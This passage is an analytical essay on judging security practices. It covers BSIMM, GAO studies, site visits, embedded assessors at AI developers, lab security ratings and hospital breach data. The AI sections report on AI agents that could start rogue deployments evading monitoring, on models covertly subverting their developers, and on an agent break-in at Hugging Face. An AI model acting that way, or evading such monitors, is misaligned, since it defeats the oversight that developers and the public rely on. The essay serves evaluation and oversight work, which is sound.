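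Suppose instead that B did everything A did, plus ten more activities. That would be some evidence in B's favour, since few of these activities are likely to do harm. But B might run all 50 half-heartedly with the same number of staff, have far more software to protect, or face much better attackers. Somebody would have to match scorecards with breach records to find out how strongly a higher count predicts fewer breaches.

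Synopsys reports a gap of about this size between two groups of real firms. In 2022, firms with a group of *security champions*, who are developers and other staff interested in security who promote it in their own teams, scored on average 13 points (about 35 percent) higher than firms without one, which implies roughly 50 activities against 37. Up to three of those points follow from the definition, because three of the activities on the list involve setting up, training or recruiting the champions. Larger and older firms may also be more likely to have champions. The comparison doesn't show that appointing champions caused the rest of the gap, or that it made the firms' software safer.

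### Popularity among volunteers

BSIMM is intended as a description, and its only goal, according to Synopsys, is "to observe and report". Synopsys compares the work to visiting restaurants and noticing that their omelettes contain three eggs, without concluding that they should. McGraw and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they would have liked a common metric that could show that software was becoming more secure, but the nine companies had no metric in common, so they settled for "measuring activities under the assumption that such activities result in more secure software".

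BSIMM records what is popular among firms that chose to take part in what is now a commercial service, so its finding that 86 percent use outside penetration testers applies to participants and not to companies in general. A practice can also become popular for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Black Duck reports that nearly 30 percent more organisations now produce software bills of materials, which are lists of the components in a piece of software, and it attributes the increase to government requirements. The increase is good evidence that firms respond to regulation, but much weaker evidence that the lists prevent attacks.

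McGraw and colleagues partly answered this from the start. They call the activities "actual practices" rather than best practices, and they advise a firm that lacks a common activity to know why, not to adopt it automatically. That is a good answer as long as everyone uses BSIMM as a description. They also point out that the participants firmly believe their activities have made their software more secure. This is less convincing, because an executive who has spent years building a programme is hardly neutral about whether it worked.

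The project's owners haven't always been so careful. Black Duck's data sheet calls BSIMM a "what works" report made up of "proven activities", and Synopsys wrote that the most common activities are probably important to every programme. Synopsys also compared the approach to *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*, a business book about the qualities that successful people share. To learn whether a habit makes people effective, a researcher would also need to know how common it is among ineffective people. BSIMM has no comparison group of firms whose software is known to be insecure.

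The word "maturity" in BSIMM's name adds to the confusion. BSIMM sorts activities into three levels, which originally ran from straightforward to advanced. Synopsys later assigned levels by how often assessors saw each activity, and in 2022 it moved controlling open-source risk from level 3 to level 2 because more firms were doing it. Under the 2009 scoring method, a firm with no other level 3 activity in that area would have dropped a level even though its practices hadn't changed.

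### Organisations with good reputations

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, faced the same difficulty a decade before BSIMM. Its auditors kept finding weak security at the agencies, and two senators asked it to study organisations that did better. GAO chose eight for *Information Security Management* (1998), relying mainly on recommendations from accounting firms and the Computer Security Institute, a membership body, because both could compare many organisations. The eight included an electric utility, a state university, a retailer and a computer vendor, and each had between 3,500 and 100,000 computer users. GAO agreed not to name the organisations, most of which considered the subject sensitive.

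The researchers interviewed senior security managers, analysed documents and visited the organisations. They identified 16 practices, such as holding business managers accountable for security risks and giving the central security group direct access to senior executives. Security managers at all eight organisations agreed that the 16 practices were key to making their programmes effective. Yet some organisations hadn't fully implemented all 16, and it's hard to see how a practice that an organisation hasn't adopted could explain its good security.

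Choosing organisations by reputation is a bigger problem, because GAO might have found many of the same practices if it had also visited eight organisations with poor reputations. Throughout the guide, GAO does compare the organisations it chose with federal agencies, whose security it knew from its audits. But agencies also differ from a retailer or a bank in their budgets, hiring and incentives, any of which could explain weaker security.

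It's also unclear what the reputations rested on. GAO looked for organisations that had made significant progress in measuring how security helped or hurt their business, but found none, even after the institute had polled its most active members. GAO notes that many losses are never discovered and that organisations keep others quiet. So the people who recommended the eight probably judged them largely by the practices they could see. If so, the study found those practices partly because it had selected organisations that visibly had them. *Information Security Risk Assessment* (1999), GAO's follow-up, also studied organisations known for good practice, this time four.

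BSIMM started similarly, with its founders setting out to interview organisations "known to be highly effective". Both studies are useful for finding ideas that large organisations have put into practice, but they can't show that those ideas made the organisations secure.

### What a visit adds

GAO's researchers toured facilities and watched practices in operation in only a few cases, so most of the guide is based on documents and interviews with managers, who don't hear about everything. One organisation in the study began including custodians and security guards in its security training after a night guard playing games on a computer accidentally destroyed important data. If an interviewer had asked the security manager before the incident who could reach that data, the manager probably wouldn't have mentioned the guard.

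At an AI developer that requires two people to approve any copy of its weights, a visiting assessor could ask an engineer to request a copy of a harmless test file, then watch how the request is handled. The second approver might click "approve" within seconds without reading the request. Or the engineer might mention that the approval tool is slow, so the team keeps a working copy somewhere else. Staff may not bring up workarounds like these in an interview simply because they think of them as the normal way to do the job.

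A visiting assessor can also ask an administrator to open the live access settings, rather than a slide that summarises them, and then count the accounts that can read the full weights. To look for systems missing from the company's list, the assessor can compare the list with the bills for computing and storage, since the company may still be paying for a server that nobody remembers.

Site visits also have limits. The company usually knows when the assessor is coming and chooses what to show, and the assessor sees only one place on one day. Model weights are often stored in a data centre that belongs to another company, so a tour of the developer's head office may not include any of the machines that hold them.

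A demonstration also shows only how people behave when they know someone is watching. One organisation in GAO's study avoided this problem when it tested its disaster recovery plan. It staged a bomb scare, waited until the employees had left the building, and then told them to assume the bomb had destroyed it and to carry out the plan. The exercise exposed weaknesses that an interviewer would have been unlikely to discover by asking whether the organisation had a plan.

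### Corroborating the answers

A financial services corporation in GAO's study had a good way to check how far it could trust its managers' accounts. At the start of an audit, the auditors asked managers what weaknesses their operations had and what they planned to do about them. The auditors then did their own review and compared their findings with the managers' answers. They rated both the effectiveness of the controls and the managers' understanding of the weaknesses from 1 to 5. A manager with poor controls could still get a good rating for awareness by naming every problem that the auditors later found.

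Outside assessors could copy this method. If a developer's security chief names eight weaknesses and the assessor finds those eight and no others, the assessor has some reason to trust the chief on matters there was no time to check. If the assessor finds five serious weaknesses that the chief didn't mention, the rest of the interview deserves much less weight, even if the chief was honest. The method also gives managers a reason to admit problems, whereas an interview scored only on practices rewards them for claiming as many as possible.

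Interviewers can also ask people in different positions the same question. In 43 cases, BSIMM's assessors interviewed both a firm's central security group and one or more of its business units. Synopsys did this to build a picture of the whole firm, but it also makes it possible to check one group's answers against another's. If the central group says that every project gets a code review, someone in a business unit can confirm or contradict that. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both learned the answer from the same policy document.

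Asking about a particular case helps. "Do two people approve every copy?" is easy to answer with a yes, while "Who approved the last one, and what did they look at?" has an answer that the assessor can compare with the log. The assessor should pick the case, because the company would naturally pick one that went well. Letting a company review its own scorecard, as the first BSIMM study did, is a weaker check, because it will catch activities the interviewer missed but few companies will ask for a lower score.

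### A small group of AI developers

BSIMM can compare a firm with more than a hundred others. The Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies covers nine, the same number BSIMM started with. If all nine agreed to interviews, the results would cover the whole group and have no sampling error. But each company would account for 11 percentage points of any result, and there would be too few companies to compare by age or type. It would also be hard to keep the answers anonymous. BSIMM can report that one firm in 121 carries out some activity without identifying the firm, but people who work in AI could often guess which of nine companies it was.

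AI developers could use BSIMM for their ordinary software, as Google and Microsoft did in the first study. They would need to add items for model weights, which none of the 125 activities in the 2022 list specifically covers. They would also need to drop the rule that only observed activities can go on the list. That rule keeps untested opinions out of BSIMM, but a list based on nine companies would omit every safeguard that none of them has built yet. A developer could therefore match the best of its peers on every observed activity and still fall short of SL5, RAND's highest security level.

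## Outside assessors inside AI companies

An assessor who visits a company for a day depends on it for nearly everything, including the list of systems and the choice of people to talk to. During 2026, several AI developers agreed to give outsiders access to unreleased models, internal records and, in some cases, a place to work in the office. An outside evaluator who works inside a company on these terms is called an *embedded assessor*.

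Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, argues for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo points out that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time. Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs the model. An outsider can't check that by testing the model alone.

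### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Its conclusions apply to the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model so that it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a new model release.

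Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. Some of this information came from their answers to a detailed questionnaire, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a secondary summary. METR ran its own evaluations and sent each company a private report with results and tentative recommendations. In April the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and in May METR published its report on all four.

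METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR had different kinds of evidence for the three parts of that conclusion. It could test the agents' means directly by measuring how well the models did on tasks, and it could look for signs of motive in their behaviour and reasoning. Opportunity depends on the safeguards around the agents, and there METR had to rely much more on what the companies told it. For example, to confirm a company's claim that it monitors 95 percent of its agents' work, an assessor would need the monitoring logs and an independent record of where the agents ran, since talking to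 the agents couldn't confirm the figure.

METR had direct evidence about one company's safeguards because one of its staff members had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. An Anthropic employee had started that collaboration separately from the pilot. METR's overall finding on monitoring was that the safeguards of early 2026 left agents a plausible opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The evidence behind this finding could mislead if used to compare the companies, because an assessor who attacks one company's monitoring and only reads the others' descriptions of theirs will almost certainly find more flaws at the first, even if its monitoring is the best of the group.

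METR describes the work in its *Progress Report* (2026) as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far, and it may well be. But the part on safeguards is still largely an inventory of practices, though it draws on better information than a public questionnaire could produce and includes one attack exercise.

### Silent exits and redactions

METR did not need the companies' approval for its public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments.

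METR is unusually frank about the other ways the companies could influence the result. Any company could leave the pilot without explanation until it had approved the release of some of its information. According to URIBurner, METR would then have treated it as never having taken part. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth started and left. The option to leave probably helped persuade four competitors to take part in something new, but it also meant that a company with alarming results could have kept them out of the report.

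Companies could also redact non-public information about themselves or have METR anonymize it. METR's report opens by stating that, except where noted, none of the additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. This statement is valuable because readers would otherwise have to guess whether the missing material would change the result. But it depends on METR's judgement of what was important, which METR acknowledges was subjective. METR removed a number of details that supported its main claims without mentioning the removals in the text. Readers may therefore know what METR really concluded but have too little evidence to check it.

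According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its work. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs companies to invite it back, and it says that its working relationships affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. For example, METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

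Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is normal good practice. The decision to avoid comparisons has a bigger drawback, because governments and customers who read the report would often like to know which company's safeguards are weakest.

### Who controls the findings

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the pilot. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside assessors should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them access similar to an employee's.

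The companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to an October Reuters report published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

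Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

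These replies partly confirm the report. A right to approve reports from new firms is editorial control, even if temporary, and it applies to the evaluators whose independence readers have had the least chance to judge. Anthropic had named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but in October Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, the programme's first report could need Anthropic's approval.

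OpenAI's position is easier to defend, because any company that lets outsiders read its source code will want to keep some of it unpublished. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a description of how a monitor decides which actions to flag would interest a competitor, but readers would also need it to judge whether the monitor works. Reuters also saw a type of contract already in use that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

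### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff and *checkpoints*, the saved copies of a model from different stages of its training.

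The four differ a lot in their details. METR's assessment concerns OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

| Assessor | Task | Models and records | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Relevant code and data, selected training results, checkpoints, flagged behaviour | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including evidence |
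| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documentation | Its own report, with redactions; no results on internal-only models |
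| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by studying the models' internals | Internal models and systems | Findings as the work goes on, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess four claims: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can't do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

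Transluce set out its own conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its team has six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each member. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and office space. Transluce can ask for more access at any point. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

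The right to publish the company's refusals may be the most useful term in the agreement. A company that refuses a request has to expect readers to ask why, and readers can give the findings less weight. Apollo has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

### The objections and OpenAI's answer

Most critics found these terms much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR had said in that proposal that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The article also objects that OpenAI sets different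 terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

The limits on assessors' contact with staff drew some of the strongest criticism. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

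In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in operating effectiveness, because an assessor could find that a monitor catches most of the misbehaviour in a set of transcripts without learning whether staff read its alerts.

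OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can get formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

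Several standards have been proposed, but none is generally accepted. Transluce will document its conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels proposed by the auditing organisation AVERI. Altman could have kept a promise of employee-like access without waiting for a standard, because OpenAI already knows what its employees can see.

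In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI was giving it less than they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI interpreted the evaluation's scope as covering only one part of a model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. This makes it hard for an outsider to say who is right.

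But the scope matters a great deal for Apollo's first claim. If Apollo examines one stage of training and finds that it rewards deception, it has refuted the claim that training gave no incentive for subversion. If it finds no such reward, the incentive could still be in a stage it didn't see. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. For readers, that would be better than a favourable finding based on too little evidence.

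### What an inside assessor can miss

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or provide additional evidence for them. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has a more demanding aim: to verify or falsify a developer's claims. To falsify a claim, an assessor usually has to find something the company doesn't know or would prefer not to mention, and the terms of access determine how likely the assessor is to find it.

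Interviews can miss a practice that only a few employees know about. Suppose 200 employees work with model weights, and five of them know that one team keeps an unapproved copy. An assessor who interviews ten of the 200 at random has a 77 percent chance of missing all five. With 50 random interviews, the chance falls to 23 percent. If the company chooses the interviewees, it may pick the people who know the official procedure best, even without intending to hide anything, and the assessor could interview 50 people without hearing about the copy.

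Employees also have to feel able to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with the outside team that investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to keep quiet. Apollo's terms require a record of every formal conversation, which could make employees more cautious but also protects both sides against misquotation.

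Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for two weeks, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence from the records. The rule is reasonable because the engineer could be wrong, but it gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence most likely to contradict its account. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but readers would then know only that a gap exists, not how serious it is.

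Short engagements make it harder to observe rare failures. If a safeguard fails at random about once every six months, it has a 21 percent chance of failing at least once during a six-week engagement and a 49 percent chance during a four-month one. Old records can make up for much of this. An assessor with two years of logs can look for failures that happened before the engagement began. Transluce will have many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, so its six-week engagement may reveal more than its length suggests. But the company has to hand over the records early enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit.

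Transluce, like METR, takes no fee in the engagements whose terms are public. Other financial ties may matter more. According to thezvi, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work for OpenAI also looks partly like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the results. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders have less reason to treat the results as an independent opinion. Unpaid assessors can also hold back. METR and Redwood said they worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this affected how they wrote, edited and redacted their report.

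Redactions limit what readers can learn even when the assessor has seen everything. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although risks from internal use are one of the main arguments for embedding assessors. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception in an internal one, the board's committee would learn about the missed deception but the public would not. The committee could act on the finding, but a reader of the public report would be wrong to take the absence of results about internal models as good news.

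### A security rating without a method

The embedded assessments at OpenAI focus on how models behave rather than on whether someone could steal them. The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five levels of security against theft. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

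Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), she said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access to sensitive information. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and should be required to.

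Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic said defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment and cooperation with government, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic also said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and placed strict limits on the use of computers for development, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports. The report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

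Anthropic had already admitted to similar weaknesses. According to The Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading AI developer had reached the required level. The admission is more credible than a claim of strong security would be, because a company has little to gain by inventing weaknesses. Its statement about other developers is weaker evidence, since it makes Anthropic look better and Anthropic presumably can't inspect its competitors' systems.

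The two accounts are only loosely consistent. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees, while SL4 and SL5 cover leading state-sponsored groups. If Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders" include a disgruntled engineer acting alone, then Anthropic falls below SL3 by its own report. But if the phrase means employees recruited and trained by a foreign intelligence service, Anthropic could have the same weakness and still fully meet SL3.

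The published accounts of the reviews don't settle this, because they leave out who did the reviews, when, on which systems and how. The reviewers may have compared each company's practices with RAND's SL3 list, attacked its systems, or interviewed staff and formed an opinion. Judged against the list, a company that takes nine days to install critical updates on its production systems, instead of the seven that RAND allows at SL3, would be "just below SL3" even if it met every other item. A company whose defences usually held against a skilled outside team but failed once might get the same rating from a test attack. The first company could fix its problem by installing updates sooner, while the second would have to find out how the attackers got in and what else they could have reached.

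RAND didn't define "just below" a level, and the phrase suggests that little more work is needed. That would be wrong if the one missing item left a route to the weights open. A rating for a whole company also hides differences between its systems, such as a research cluster with weaker protection than the servers that run a public product.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* and Rosen had both reached judgements similar to the reviewers' rating, and Anthropic conceded that it couldn't stop the most capable attackers. This agreement may not confirm the rating, because so few people study these companies' security that they may have relied on one another or on the same conversations with staff. The reviewers could make their rating much more useful, without helping a thief, by publishing the date of the review, the kinds of system it covered, the attackers they had in mind and whether anyone had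 tried to break in.

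## Field data and randomised trials on whether practices reduce breaches

A security rating would be more informative if someone had checked that organisations with the right practices suffer fewer breaches. Researchers can test this with *field data*, by comparing the breach records of organisations with and without a practice. They can also run a *randomised trial*, in which they choose at random who gets the practice and then compare the two groups' outcomes.

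Random assignment matters because organisations normally choose their own security practices. A bank that buys software to detect intruders may be larger and richer than one that doesn't, and it may attract more attackers. Any of these differences could explain a gap in their breach records. When chance decides who gets the practice, such differences tend to even out in large groups, and any gap that remains is probably due to the practice. But few companies would let a researcher decide at random whether they get a firewall. Nearly all the evidence on whole organisations therefore comes from field data, while the trials mostly test cheap measures that a company can give to some employees and not to others.

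### How a useful practice can look harmful

Field data can mislead even if every organisation answers honestly. The invented figures below show three ways this can happen.

| Problem | What the practice really does | Recorded breaches with it | Recorded breaches without it | What it seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the practice notice more | Halves breaches | 9 of 100 firms | 6 of 100 firms | Increases breaches by 50% |
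| Firms under attack buy the practice | Halves breaches | 7 of 40 firms | 6 of 60 firms | Increases breaches by 75% |
| Some firms that say "yes" have gaps | Cuts breaches by 90% if there are no gaps | 11 of 100 firms | 20 of 100 firms | Cuts breaches by 45% |

*Detection bias* arises when firms that look harder for breaches find more of them. Suppose that ten of 100 firms with security monitoring suffer a breach, compared with 20 of 100 firms without it. Firms with monitoring notice nine in ten of their breaches, and the others notice three in ten. A researcher who relies on reported breaches will count nine among the firms with monitoring and six among the others, and wrongly conclude that monitoring is harmful.

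*Reverse causation* means that attacks lead firms to adopt the practice. Suppose criminals attacked 20 of 100 firms last year and are still trying. All 20 adopt the practice, as do 20 of the other 80. Without the practice, a firm under attack has a 60 percent chance of a breach and any other firm has a 10 percent chance. The practice halves both. On average, the 40 adopters have seven breaches (17.5 percent) and the 60 other firms have six (10 percent), so adopters have the higher breach rate even though the practice halves each firm's risk.

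Partial coverage makes a practice look weaker than it is. Suppose 100 firms say they have the practice, but 50 of them left some systems out and attackers always find those systems. Those 50 firms have ten breaches, as many as if they had done nothing, while the 50 with full coverage have one. Because the form records a "yes" for all 100 firms, the data show 11 breaches among them without separating the two groups.

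A researcher can reduce the second problem by checking whether the practice or the attack came first. This check doesn't remove detection bias, because a firm that installs monitoring in March will detect, and so report, more breaches from April onwards.

### Security technology in hospitals

US hospitals are useful for this kind of research because the law requires them to protect patients' records, and a commercial database lists the technologies that most of them use. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed the hospitals in that database from 2005 to 2013, starting with 3,998 and ending with 5,882. They counted up to ten security technologies at each hospital, from basics such as firewalls and antivirus software to encryption and fingerprint scanners. They found 938 publicly announced breaches over the nine years.

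The number of breaches researchers find depends heavily on how they count. If a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted every hospital in the chain as breached, because most chains keep a shared index of patients. This is probably one reason they found 515 hospitals with breaches between 2005 and 2010, while Kwon and Johnson had found 234 in the same databases.

Angst and colleagues found that hospitals with more security technology had more breaches, the opposite of what they expected. Each additional technology was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a breach in 2005. The link seemed to grow slightly stronger over the years, although that trend could be due to chance.

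They explain this by distinguishing *substantive* adopters, which make a practice part of their daily work, from *symbolic* adopters, which have it mainly so that regulators, owners or the public can see it. For example, a hospital that adopts symbolically could buy an intrusion detector but have nobody to read its alerts.

No database records which hospitals are substantive adopters and which are symbolic, so the researchers used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two hidden groups by how their breach risk changed over time. Risk stayed roughly flat after 2006 in one group, which they labelled substantive, and climbed steeply in the other, which they labelled symbolic.

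The breach data can't confirm these labels, though they may be right. The model identified the second group by its rising breaches, so the increase in breaches among "symbolic" adopters is not an independent finding. The kinds of hospital that tended to fall into each group provide some independent support. As the researchers had predicted from theories of how organisations seek approval, hospitals that were smaller, older, run for profit or religious, and those in smaller chains, were more likely to be in the symbolic group. Their prediction that teaching hospitals would also be symbolic adopters was wrong. A simpler explanation would fit most of the same facts, since small, old hospitals may have had too little money and too few specialists to keep up with attackers, even if they sincerely tried.

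The symbolic group must also have been small, no more than about one hospital in 20 if the model fits the data. In the model, the group's risk of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, but only 2 percent of all hospitals had a breach that year.

Even among the substantive adopters, more technology was not associated with fewer breaches. Angst and colleagues' estimates show only that the risk stopped rising for this group. In their introduction they write that security investments were effective for these adopters, but later in the paper they describe the benefit more modestly as preventing losses.

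The researchers tested for reverse causation by checking whether technology in one year predicted breaches in later years, and whether breaches predicted later purchases. The results hardly changed. This makes it less likely that hospitals were simply buying technology after a breach, but a hospital that expects an attack may buy it beforehand. Detection bias is harder to rule out, because the researchers cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten, and hospitals with better tools presumably discover more. They also couldn't tell whether a hospital used a technology everywhere or only in some departments. The study establishes fairly well that the number of security products a hospital owns is a poor guide to how safe its data is, but the reason is still unknown.

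### Attesting to a standard

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied a federal scheme under which hospitals attested that they had reached "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which included protecting the data. To account better for differences between hospitals, they first matched attesting hospitals with others that looked about equally likely to attest, then compared how breaches changed in the two groups (*difference-in-differences*). If breaches fell from six to four per hundred hospitals in the attesting group and from six to five in the other, they would attribute only one of the two fewer breaches per hundred to attestation, because breaches also fell by one in the other group.

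The results depended on the type of breach. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further reduction the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and breaches by malicious staff.

A single total for all breaches would have hidden this pattern. Accidents may have risen early on because employees were struggling with new systems, or the hospitals may have begun to notice mistakes they used to miss. The result for malicious staff matters most for AI developers, whose safeguards have to stop people such as bribed or disgruntled engineers. But deliberate theft by employees is probably rare in hospitals, and a study can easily miss an effect on rare events.

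*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier analysis of 243 hospitals, examined how compliance and security affect each other. At hospitals with mature security operations, breaches damaged compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. The study measured *perceived* compliance, so breaches may have changed the hospitals' view of their compliance rather than compliance itself. Either way, a regulator who compared compliance with breaches at these hospitals could have seen a link and wrongly concluded that compliance reduced breaches.

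### Software packages

Open-source software offers far more cases, and researchers can measure its security practices without surveys. Scorecard, a tool from the industry group OpenSSF, automatically checks a project's public files for 18 practices, such as whether the project reviews code changes and whether anyone still maintains it. Zahan and colleagues used it to score 767,389 packages from npm and 191,158 from PyPI, two large public collections of reusable code. They measured how common the practices were but did not check whether packages that followed them were safer.

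*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) examines whether security practices lead to fewer vulnerabilities, on the grounds that none of the many guidelines for secure software had shown which practices improve security. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) examines the question again for npm packages, using control variables to account for other differences between them.

Allowing for those differences is essential because the number of known vulnerabilities depends on how many people look for them. A popular package with careful maintainers may have many reported flaws because thousands of users and researchers examine it, while a neglected one may have none because nobody has checked. The automatic scores can also miss practices that are in use. Several practices, including signed releases and *fuzzing* (feeding a program random input to make it fail), scored low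 across both collections because Scorecard relies on other systems to detect them. For example, a team that fuzzes with private tools could score zero for fuzzing.

### What insurers' claims add

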